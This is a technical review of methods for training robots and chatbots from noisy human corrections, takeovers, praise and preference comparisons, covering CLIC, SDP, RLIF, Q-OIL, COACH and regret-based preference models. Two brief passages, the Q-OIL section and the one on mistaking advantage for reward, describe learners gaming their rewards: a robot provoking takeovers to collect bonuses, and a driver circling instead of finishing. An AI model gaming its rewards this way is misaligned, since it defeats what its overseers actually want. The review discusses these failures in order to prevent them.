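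The ε = 1.0 in the paper's appendix could mean a ball of zero radius or one of full radius, but the results with misdirected corrections make much more sense if it means full radius. A correction of the right length that points 45 degrees off lands 0.77 times that length from the best action. A ball with ε = 0.5 would therefore always exclude the best action, and a ball of zero radius would amount to behaviour cloning. Yet ball sets succeeded in 96 per cent of runs.

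In a smaller test with a single state and two action dimensions, Li and colleagues plotted what each method had learned from six or seven noisy corrections. Implicit cloning favoured the individual human actions, and pairwise labels favoured a large region that contained none of the data. CLIC's preferred action was close to the true one. As the researchers shrank CLIC's balls, its single preferred region split into clusters around the human actions, and it behaved more and more like implicit cloning.

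### When the ball misses

Ball sets failed completely with relative corrections because the label excluded the best action whenever it was more than 0.3 away from the robot's. The script's nudge had a length of 0.2, and with ε = 0.5 the ball around its endpoint had a radius of 0.1, so it covered only actions between 0.1 and 0.3 away from the robot's. Because the script corrected only differences above 0.2, the ball contained the best action only if it was between 0.2 and 0.3 away.

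The open-ended polytope sets always contained the best action, which was almost guaranteed because the script's direction was exact. The result shows that a policy can learn from direction alone, but it does not show that a person's directions are good enough. A later version of D-COACH, which uses a learned model of the supervisor to keep old nudges up to date, reached 39 per cent.

Li and colleagues also ran TwoArm-Lift with a script that corrected one arm at a time. The label keeps the robot's own action for the other arm, even if that action is also wrong. Policies trained with polytope sets still succeeded in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 92 per cent for ball sets and just under 90 per cent for Diffusion Policy. The ball contains the best action only if the uncorrected arm's error is smaller than the ball's radius.

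### How much the settings matter

Li and colleagues chose the shape of the sets, including the polytope's angle α, to suit each kind of feedback. Their choices in effect relied on information about the supervisor's reliability that a designer working with a new person wouldn't have.

Their test of α on the Square task suggests that this mattered less than it might seem. With accurate corrections, success declined only when α exceeded 120 degrees, because the set then included too many bad actions. With directions 45 degrees off, it declined when α was below 90 degrees, because the cone no longer included the best action. An angle of about 100 degrees would have worked for both. But the researchers also chose the 45-degree error, and a supervisor who was 70 degrees off would need an angle of at least 140 degrees, which is in the range where success declined with accurate corrections.

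Success dropped sharply at a temperature T of 0.001, which gives the set an almost hard edge. It also fell at T = 1, where actions inside and outside the set get similar weights. Treating all actions in a set alike, instead of weighting them by the current policy, did much worse even with accurate corrections.

### CLIC with a person

In the robot trials, a person using a six-axis mouse replaced the script. The Insert-T task required the robot to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, which can take several changes of contact. Li and colleagues tested each method from ten starting positions at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, CLIC succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, Diffusion Policy in 30 per cent and implicit cloning in 10 per cent. At the easy level, all three completed the task at a similar rate.

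CLIC succeeded eight times and Diffusion Policy three, but the sample is small. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least five would still occur about 7 times in 100. The person also gave the corrections while CLIC was learning, so the data later used to train the other two methods concentrated on CLIC's mistakes. CLIC did about as well when it too was trained on the finished dataset, so live interaction alone doesn't explain its lead.

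Li and colleagues used the bell-curve version of CLIC for two more tasks. After 74 minutes of training, a robot always caught a swinging ball within two attempts, but caught it on the first attempt only 40 per cent of the time. A robot learning to pour marbles into a bowl raised its success rate from 60 to 90 per cent over its last 15 episodes. The supervisor gave full corrections at first and switched to nudges once the robot was roughly right, using both kinds of signal within 40 minutes.

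### Sets for sequences of actions

CLIC chooses one action at a time, but many current robot policies plan a short sequence, called an action chunk, and carry out part of it before planning again. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the sets to chunks of 16 actions. During a takeover, the program records what the robot would have done at each step and builds a ball around each of the human's actions. A chunk is acceptable if all 16 actions are inside their balls.

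The method, known as SDP, also assumes that each human action is better than the robot's, given only what the robot could see at the start of the chunk. The robot's later actions in a chunk might have made sense after its own earlier ones, but the supervisor had taken control by then. Li and colleagues say that relative corrections might break the assumption, and they restrict SDP to takeovers.

CLIC's loss also needs the probability of each candidate action, which a diffusion model doesn't readily provide. SDP gets round this by generating its own targets:

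1. Start from random numbers or from the human's chunk.
2. Run the current policy's last 16 denoising steps.
3. After every step, replace any action that is outside its ball with the human's action.
4. Train the policy to reproduce the chunk that comes out.

The targets are therefore roughly the actions the current policy would take if it had to stay close to the human's. As the radius of the balls shrinks to zero, every target becomes the human's action chunk, and the method becomes ordinary Diffusion Policy.

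Li and colleagues used the same four simulated tasks, but the policies now saw camera images and controlled positions instead of speeds. Average success rates were:

| Method | Accurate takeovers | Noisy takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| SDP | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| Diffusion Policy | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| Diffusion Policy with an added pairwise loss | 69.1 | 62.1 |
| CLIC | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| Implicit cloning | 55.9 | 29.3 |

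CLIC does worse than Diffusion Policy here even with noisy labels, where it was far ahead in the earlier experiments. The policy model, the kind of control and the type of noise can evidently matter as much as the labelling strategy. The noise was also milder this time, because the researchers capped it so that it wouldn't drown out the supervisor's guidance.

The fairest comparisons are between methods that use the same kind of policy. SDP outperformed Diffusion Policy, and CLIC outperformed implicit cloning, with both accurate and noisy labels. In both pairs, the sets helped more when the labels were noisy. Adding the pairwise loss made Diffusion Policy worse with both kinds of label, which is further evidence that pairwise comparisons are too little guidance for flexible policies.

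How SDP generates its targets also affects its success rate. When Li and colleagues only nudged the denoising towards the human's actions, without forcing the result into the balls, success fell from 98.8 to 89.0 per cent with accurate labels and from 94.6 to 44.8 per cent with noisy ones. Moving actions that fell outside the ball to a random point inside it worked almost as well as moving them to its centre.

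As with CLIC, the researchers adjusted the size of the ball to the noise. Its radius was 0.1 times the distance between the two actions for accurate takeovers and 0.6 times for noisy ones. They report that results were stable over a wide range of radii but worse when the ball was very large or, for noisy labels, very small.

A repeat of the Insert-T task used 40 starting positions per difficulty level, four times as many as before. After 50 demonstrations, neither SDP nor Diffusion Policy solved any of the hard cases. After 40 more episodes of human corrections, SDP solved 35 of them and Diffusion Policy 23, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the medium cases, SDP solved 39 and Diffusion Policy 35, a difference too small to show which is better. The corrections again came from supervising SDP, the set-based method, so they addressed its mistakes.

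A table-assembly experiment showed that takeovers can be useful whichever labelling rule is used to turn them into targets. Both methods did better with 30 demonstrations plus corrections than with 60 demonstrations, with about the same amount of data. Tightening parts took up 41 per cent of the demonstration steps but was not the main difficulty. The corrections mostly covered inserting the parts, where the robot tended to fail.

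### Relabelling the robot's own steps

SDP discards every step the robot takes without help. Li and colleagues compared several ways of using those steps, including SeRA, the method in *Old Experience, New Lessons* that relabels them using later policies. All the methods below build on SDP, and the figures are average success rates over five simulated tasks. In the online tests each method collected its own data, while in the offline tests they all shared one dataset.

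| What the method does with the robot's own steps | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (SDP) | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Copies all of them (IWR) | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Copies them except just before a takeover (Sirius) | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Copies them from successful runs (CEILing) | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| Copies the new labels exactly | 79.2 | 54.8 |
| Keeps only the human actions in mixed chunks (StepMask) | 91.5 | 94.8 |
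| Puts balls around the new labels as well (SeRA) | 94.7 | 97.0 |

On average, copying the robot's old actions was worse than discarding them. This counts against the assumption behind IWR and Sirius that an unchallenged action is worth repeating. However, the scripted supervisor made that assumption especially unlikely to hold. It ignored errors below a threshold and waited longer between checks as training went on, so some actions went unchallenged only because it wasn't checking. A person who watched constantly might have given IWR and Sirius better data.

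When a takeover ends halfway through a chunk, SDP discards the whole chunk, while StepMask learns from the human's steps and ignores the rest. This change is simpler than relabelling, and it alone raised the online average from 87.6 to 91.5 per cent, more than half of SeRA's gain over SDP. Relabelling added the other 3.2 points.

SeRA accepts a new label only if at least ten later versions of the policy are available and their actions vary little. Without this filter, offline success fell from 96.3 to 31.4 per cent on Square and from 98.9 to 9.5 per cent on a three-piece assembly task. With the filter but with the balls' radius close to zero, success was 59.4 per cent on Square and 36.3 per cent on the assembly task. The balls therefore helped considerably but could not make up for unreliable labels.

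They also don't protect against an error that the robot made and all the later versions repeat. The radius equals the distance between the new label and the robot's old action. In this case the two are the same, so the radius is zero and the error becomes an exact target.

In one test, a real robot had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, StepMask in 12 and SDP in 8. The trials used only two arrangements of the plant, with small variations. SeRA's lead over SDP is probably real, but its four-trial lead over StepMask could easily be chance. IWR failed every time the top tomato was at the back.

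### Supervisors who judge better than they drive

In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested the timing of takeovers with RLIF, a method that penalises the step before each takeover. They trained simulated supervisors of different skill levels for a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robotic hand that turns a pen. In one version, the supervisor intervened when a separate value function rated the supervisor's action clearly above the robot's. In another, it intervened at random. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

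| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, informative takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, takeovers when actions differ | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

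With informative takeovers, RLIF's scores on the walker and the hopper hardly depended on the supervisor's skill. A supervisor who scored about 20 trained a walker that scored 103. HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's actions, so it did much worse when the supervisor was poor. With the best walker supervisor, HG-DAgger with random takeovers slightly beat RLIF, although Luo and colleagues state that RLIF was consistently better.

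Luo and colleagues programmed the informative supervisors with the same takeover rule that they use to justify RLIF, so these supervisors were guaranteed to satisfy the method's assumption. RLIF performed worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that good judgement can make up for poor control, but it did not measure how often people have good judgement without good control.

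The random takeovers contain no information about when the robot is doing badly, yet the hopper still scored 75 with the worst supervisor and 104 with one that scored about 40. Some of RLIF's success on this task must come from something other than the timing of takeovers, perhaps the data it starts with or the supervisor's actions after a takeover.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of tests. The operator was an expert user, so these trials provide little evidence about a clumsy supervisor. The EIL car trial was an even smaller test of whether timing is informative, with only about one minute of human driving.

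### A simple policy behind messy demonstrations

The set-based methods above get the size of each set from a disagreement between the supervisor and the robot. A fixed collection of demonstrations provides no such disagreement. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) instead assume that every demonstrator was trying to show the same simple policy, and that mistakes make that policy look more complicated than it is.

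Their method, Counter-BC, draws a ball of fixed radius Δ around each recorded action. It then trains the policy to be confident about some action inside the ball, which doesn't have to be the one the person showed. For one state, the loss is

L = H(π̂) − log π(ball | s)

where π(ball | s) is the probability that the policy chooses an action in the ball, π̂ is the policy restricted to the ball and rescaled to sum to 1, and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The second term is what CLIC would minimise with a hard-edged set. The first is new. If the policy gives two actions in the ball a probability of 0.4 each, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. If it gives one of them 0.8 and the other nothing, the loss is 0.22.

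Sagheb and Losey rely on the neural network to keep the policy simple across states, because neural networks tend to give similar actions in similar states. The formula itself doesn't measure this simplicity. With wider balls, a smooth policy can stay inside all of them without following every small fluctuation in the data. If the balls are too wide, even a policy that takes the same action in every state can stay inside them, and the robot learns something simpler than the demonstrators meant.

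Counter-BC can smooth out slips but not a consistent exaggeration, because "what she wants plus 4 degrees" is exactly as simple a policy as "what she wants". The method therefore does not favor the correct policy, even if Δ is large enough to include it.

Sagheb and Losey collected demonstrations from 20 students, so their evidence depends less on a scripted supervisor. The students steered a car through a junction, balanced a pole on a cart and drove round a track. They were imperfect teachers, averaging about 30 out of a possible 200 time steps on the balancing task. Sagheb and Losey also used synthetic demonstrations with known kinds of noise, and existing recordings of six people of varying skill making a robot move a can.

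Averaged over these tests, Counter-BC improved on behaviour cloning by 10 per cent at the junction, 39 per cent on the balancing task, 21 per cent with the can and 2,370 per cent on the track. The last figure is so large mainly because behaviour cloning did very badly on the track. The exception was a synthetic demonstrator that usually took exactly the right action and occasionally a random one. A method that favours the most common action sometimes did better than Counter-BC in that case, because its assumption about the demonstrator was true.

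Results with the students' data also depended on Δ. When Δ was zero, Counter-BC performed like behaviour cloning. Performance rose with Δ and then fell, and it could be worse than behaviour cloning when Δ was far larger than the noise. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling the actions, with larger values for less experienced teachers. Before training, a designer therefore still has to judge how good the teachers are.

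The same 20 students also taught a real robot arm to play air hockey. The researchers trained each method 50 times, on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. The arm hit the puck more often when trained with Counter-BC than with behaviour cloning or the two other methods. Every run used data from the same 20 people, so the statistical tests are better evidence of variation between samples and training runs than of what would happen with new teachers.

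Counter-BC has particular trouble when there are several right answers. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the entropy term pushes the policy to choose one side. That may be harmless for an obstacle, but Sagheb and Losey expect the same when demonstrators have different goals. The robot would then probably learn one group's task and ignore the other's.

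## Studies of how people actually give feedback

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded human supervisors instead of simulating one with a script. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks by trial and error. They watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a six-axis mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

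### When people take over

The researchers trained a separate reference policy and its value function V for each task, so that they could judge people and robots by the same standard. The policy received a reward only when it succeeded, so V is roughly the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.6.

RLIF and MILE model a takeover as a response to how much better the human's action would be than the robot's at that moment. The recordings didn't fit this. The robot's actions were about as good, compared with the best available action, at steps where people took over as at steps where they didn't. But recent progress, V(now) − V(k steps ago), was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task.

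This result is partly due to how little a single step matters. If the robot moves the wrong way for one step and has to move back, it loses two steps, but that action is still worth 98 per cent (0.99²) of the best one. No observer could react to so small a difference. According to the protocol, participants also intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, they would explain some of the pattern. Even so, the result counts against any model that treats each step separately, as MILE does.

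### How good the corrections were

The researchers scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best one, so the best action scores 1 and worse ones score higher. Actions in human demonstrations averaged 1.91, and those during takeovers averaged 3.16. 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from success than when the person stepped in.

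The average of 3.16 is hard to take literally. One wasted move at a distance of 50 steps gives a score of only 52/50, or 1.04. An average above 3 requires many wasted moves very close to the goal, many serious mistakes such as dropping the object, or errors in the learned value function. The finding that takeovers were worse than demonstrations is more believable than the size of the gap.

People also tended to choose different actions from the policy the robot eventually learned. The people and the policy both succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they differed mostly in strategy, for example by gripping an object from the left or the right. If so, some of the low scores may be unfair to the participants, because a value function learned from one strategy can underrate another.

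The most important result for labelling, given in the appendix, is that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. A pairwise label assumes only that the human's action is better, and by this measure it would have been wrong in 30 to 48 per cent of cases. Treating the human's action as an exact target would have done even worse.

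### A simulated supervisor fitted to people

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their first finding into a model that other researchers could use in simulations:

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

The best fit to the recordings had k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α about 0.60 and β about 0.38. The researchers describe the rule as detecting stalled progress, but the fitted rule responds more to setbacks than to stalls, because a stalled robot has a difference of about 0, which is above the threshold δ. On a scale where success is worth 1, a fall of 0.158 is like going from 51 steps away from success to 81. Because β is high, the simulated supervisor also often interrupts a robot that is doing well.

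On recordings held out for testing, the model based on progress caught 61 per cent of takeovers, but only 17.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of single actions caught 45 per cent, with 11 per cent of its alarms correct. Random guessing at the rate takeovers occurred scored about 8 per cent on both measures.

For comparing algorithms, a simulated supervisor only has to put them in the right order. Four participants supervised six learning methods on two tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the ranking with simulated supervisors and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

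ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The progress model produced exactly the same order as the people did, so ρ was 1.0, higher than for the random and action-quality models.

This is weak evidence because it compares only six methods. If two neighbouring methods had swapped places, ρ would have been 0.94. Two of the six, RLIF and a reinforcement learner called HIL, failed to learn within the steps allowed, so chance may have decided their order. Two others were versions of the researchers' own algorithm. The researchers had also fitted the timing rule, the length of takeovers and the skill of the simulated corrections to recordings of people doing similar tasks. The match shows that the model can reproduce a ranking on tasks similar to those it was fitted to. Predicting the ranking for a new robot, or for people who have never controlled one, would be a much harder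 test. The model also needs a value function, so someone must already have trained a policy that can do the task.

### Takeovers as hints

If corrections are often poor, a learner can use them to decide where to explore instead of what to copy. The algorithm Q-OIL does this by adding a small bonus b to the reward for each human-controlled step. It trains two value functions towards these targets:

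Q_task: r + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

Q_opt: r + b (on human steps only) + γ · Q_task(next state, next action)

The policy favours actions with a high Q_opt. A weak behaviour cloning term, with a weight of 0.1, also pulls it towards the human's actions.

The second value function prevents the failure that Peng and colleagues saw with a reward for human-controlled steps. In the earlier run of 60 robot steps and 10 human ones, with b = 0.025, a single value function would spread the ten bonuses backwards. The robot's last step before the takeover would gain about 0.24, so the robot would learn to provoke takeovers. In Q-OIL that step gains nothing, because the future part of both targets comes from Q_task, which contains no bonuses. In simulation, Q-OIL's success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, whereas a version with a single value function did worse as the bonus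 grew.

The bonus requires a modest assumption about intent, that the places a person steers towards are worth trying. If they aren't, the task reward should eventually show it. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the training data, so the bonus matters less.

Q-OIL did best among the six methods with the four human supervisors. On a physical arm, with one supervisor and three tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), the researchers report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. They also used it to improve a large pretrained policy on two tasks that need two arms. Here the comparison method was identical except that it had no bonus:

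| Task | Success with bonus | Success without | Steps under human control, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket (30 trials) | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube (10 trials) | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The gap on the bottle task is too large to be due to chance in the test trials. Chance could explain the gap on the pouring task, because a gap of at least four in ten would occur about 18 times in 100 if the methods were equally good.

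Q-OIL can rely less on the supervisor because it has a separate signal of success. For the pen task, that signal came from a classifier the researchers trained to recognise a pen in the bowl. There is no similar test for whether a car is taking a bend at the angle its driver prefers.

### What timing reveals about the goal

The timing of a correction may be informative even when the correction is badly executed. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using data from 120 people who each spent an hour with a real robot arm. The arm tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times per person, and participants could grab it and push it elsewhere. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning from them and that successful trials would raise their pay. In fact, the robot followed planned paths, some of which led slightly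 off target or to a hole of the wrong colour, and everyone received the full bonus. The data covered 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

Most people waited before making a correction. Early corrections made up only 6.5 per cent of the data, so Wang and colleagues did not analyse them separately. A labelling rule that treats silence as approval would therefore have labelled large parts of many paths to the wrong hole as approved.

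Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when a person would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal and how clearly its movement showed where it was going. The model did better than one that used only path efficiency, the feature that noisily rational models usually rely on. They conclude that people respond to the history of the motion and not just to its current state. However, both models had access to the whole history, so the comparison shows only that people respond to more than efficiency. The progress measurements from the eight-person study are better evidence that history matters.

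The researchers then tried to work out where a person wanted the shape to go. For each candidate position on a one-centimetre grid, their program estimated how likely someone with that goal would have been to step in at that moment and to start pushing from that place in that direction. It combined the two estimates as

P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(start of the push | goal)^0.2

For corrections that began in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the path, the combination was closer to the true goal than either estimate alone. With last-moment corrections included, it did worse than the push alone. Timing also added nothing when labelling finished corrections on a task this simple, because most people let go of the arm very near the goal. It could still help a robot respond while a correction is under way.

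An earlier analysis of the same experiment, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that people intervened earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. This is a problem for RLIF, which relies on people taking over more often as the robot gets worse.

### Silence and praise

Researchers studying simple praise and punishment had already found that the same signal can mean different things. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) treated feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits, rather than as a number to maximise. Loftin, Peng and colleagues developed the idea further in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015).

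A trainer's habits affect what their silence implies about a move. In an invented example, correct and wrong moves are equally common. One trainer praises 80 per cent of correct moves and punishes 10 per cent of wrong ones. She is silent after 20 per cent of correct moves and 90 per cent of wrong ones, so when she is silent, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the move was wrong. Another trainer punishes 80 per cent of wrong moves and praises 10 per cent of correct ones, so when he is silent, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the move was right.

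A program cannot identify its trainer's feedback habits without the correct moves, which it is still learning. It can estimate both together by expectation maximisation, which alternates between updating a guess about the trainer's habits and updating a guess about the target behaviour. The user studies found that interpreting silence correctly could speed up learning significantly.

This approach lets trainers differ from one another, but it assumes that each keeps the same standard however well the learner is doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested that assumption with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The experimenters described the dog as "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same route, which avoided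 the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). These are their ratings of the first step in the third round:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (crossed the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (took the longer route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

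People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

The researchers suggested that people rate an action by its advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here both values refer to the learner's current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. This explains why praise fades, because an action's advantage shrinks to 0 as the learner adopts it. It does not explain the middle row, where the dog repeats its usual step. That step has an advantage of 0, but the dog received the harshest average rating. The difference from the "good" group was not significant. Perhaps participants were annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing.

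Their algorithm, COACH, changes the probability of an action in proportion to the feedback:

change in policy ∝ feedback × gradient of log π(a|s)

With COACH, when the trainer stops praising a good action, the feedback is 0 and the policy doesn't change. TAMER, which learns the trainer's ratings as if they were fixed, can then unlearn the action. The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. They also proved that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, but their participants' feedback met this condition only roughly.

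### What people compare

Comparisons have a similar ambiguity. The usual assumption is that a person shown two short clips prefers the one that collects more reward, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

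regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state if the learner acts perfectly from then on.

The small car from the earlier example earns +1 for each metre and −10 for a crash, which ends the run. In clip A it drives 5 metres straight at a box and ends one metre away, going too fast to stop. In clip B it slows down, covers 2 metres and ends with 20 metres of clear track to the finish. Both clips start where V* is 22. In clip A the car earns 5 and ends in a state worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the regret is 22 − (5 − 9) = 26. In clip B the regret is 22 − (2 + 20) = 0. The partial return model with β = 1 predicts that people choose A 95 per cent of the time, while the regret model predicts that they almost always choose B.

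When luck is involved, the regret model scores the decision rather than its outcome. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, counts as a poor choice even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid with roads, coins, roadblocks and sheep. They taught the workers the point values, such as +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, so they knew the reward function behind the workers' choices. After excluding workers who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average log loss in predicting these choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for random guessing.

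Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Regret predicted individual choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well. When Knox and colleagues trained on small batches of comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With large batches, both usually did well, although the researchers had by then collected extra comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which had done worse than random driving without them.

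Partial return has another weakness, which remains even when a person's comparisons are perfectly consistent. Suppose every step has a reward of -1 until the van arrives. If a program adds 2 to the reward for every step, the difference between two clips of equal length stays the same, so each comparison is exactly as likely as before. But each step now has a reward of +1, so the best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, by contrast, identify the right set of best policies.

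*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns the advantage of each action under perfect play and uses it as a reward. This is harmless if the estimates are exact, because the best action always has an advantage of 0 and every other action has less. But if errors push the values slightly above 0, driving in circles can earn more reward than finishing.

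### Changing the person to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's preferences closer to a chosen model, rather than look for a model that fit better. They used the same delivery game and tested three approaches: displaying each clip's partial return or regret, training people to work it out, and rewording the question. The control question was usually "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, which path reflected "better decision-making".

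The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers were trying to influence:

| Approach | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
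| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Every change was statistically significant except the last two for regret. In most groups, only nine or ten people gave all the answers, but the tests treat each answer as independent, so they overstate the certainty. In every control group, regret fitted better than partial return, which supports the earlier finding.

Displaying the number is impossible in practice, because a designer who could calculate it would already have the reward function. Training is practical, but the trained groups also got a different question, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so they may have been doing arithmetic rather than expressing a preference. People trained on partial return in the same game rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for those trained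 on regret. But regret took more effort, and the people trained on it found it harder to concentrate in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is why the training did not carry over.

Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better policy. In the original game, training people on partial return made their choices fit that model much better, yet the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the weakness that lets a program add a constant to the reward at every step. Rewording the question had a smaller effect on people's answers, but it improved the learned policies for both models and is easy to try. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, however, a question meant to encourage people to judge by expected outcomes moved them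 significantly towards judging by regret.

### Better models or less reliance

Theorems support using accurate models of people, but the researchers in these studies could check their models because they already knew the goal. They had taught participants the scoring, built the maze or trained a reference policy. Even then, the models improved prediction modestly. A model can also become outdated during training, because people change how they praise and when they intervene as the learner becomes more competent.

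Relying less on corrections avoids much of this and seems to do little harm when the supervisor is good. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of their simulated supervisors and found that Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest ones. With perfect supervisors, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, was competitive. Treating takeovers as hints is therefore the safer choice for a task with a reliable test of success.

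Without such a test, the learner has only the person's signals. If the eight participants are typical, even a label as loose as a half-space could be false for a third or more of corrected steps. Learning from ball sets worked despite random noise in Li and colleagues' simulations, but people who prefer a different grip will keep correcting the robot in the same direction.

A designer in this position still needs some model of the supervisor. A short practice session on a task with a known goal would show whether she punishes more than she praises, how long she waits before taking over and whether her corrections help. For comparisons, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking differently worded questions and collecting the answers to each separately. Answers to one question could show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers to another could show that buying the ticket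 was a mistake.

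## Audits of preference labels for language models

When the learner is a chatbot, the supervisor is usually one of many raters, each of whom reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers turn these choices into training targets in two main ways. They can train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a number, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs directly and replaces the reward with

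score(answer) = τ · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π₀ is the chatbot before this training and π is the chatbot during it. A larger constant τ keeps π closer to π₀. Both methods usually fit the Bradley-Terry formula, with β = 1, to the difference between the two numbers.

In the delivery-van game, researchers taught people point values and could check their choices against those values. Chatbot answers rarely have such a reference, so auditors mostly compare raters' labels with one another or with labels from people who examined the answers more carefully.

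### What a choice has to mean

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list what must be true of raters for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Every answer must have one fixed value, which each rater perceives with some personal error. The difference between a rater's errors on two answers must follow the same logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, whatever the prompt and the answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case of a more general model, and this special case holds only under specific assumptions about these distributions.

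Training a reward model on preference labels assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and make fewer mistakes as the gap between two answers grows. It also assumes that their errors favour neither answer on average, which requires raters to see whatever makes an answer good. If most raters miss a bug in a program, they err in the same direction, and the reward model learns that the buggy program is better. In 2017, a camera angle that misled labelers had the same effect.

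Developers can seldom test assumptions about a labeller's intent on a single pair of answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In a typical training set, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar answers.

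### Readings of a 75–25 split

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about vaccines. Answer A is short and answer B is detailed, and 75 pick A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's.

Now suppose some raters clicked the wrong button, so that each label had a 10 per cent chance of a random flip. If p is the share who really prefer A, the expected share of labels for A is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this to 0.75 gives p = 0.65/0.8 = 0.8125, and the gap becomes ln(0.8125/0.1875), or about 1.47. Other flip rates give other answers:

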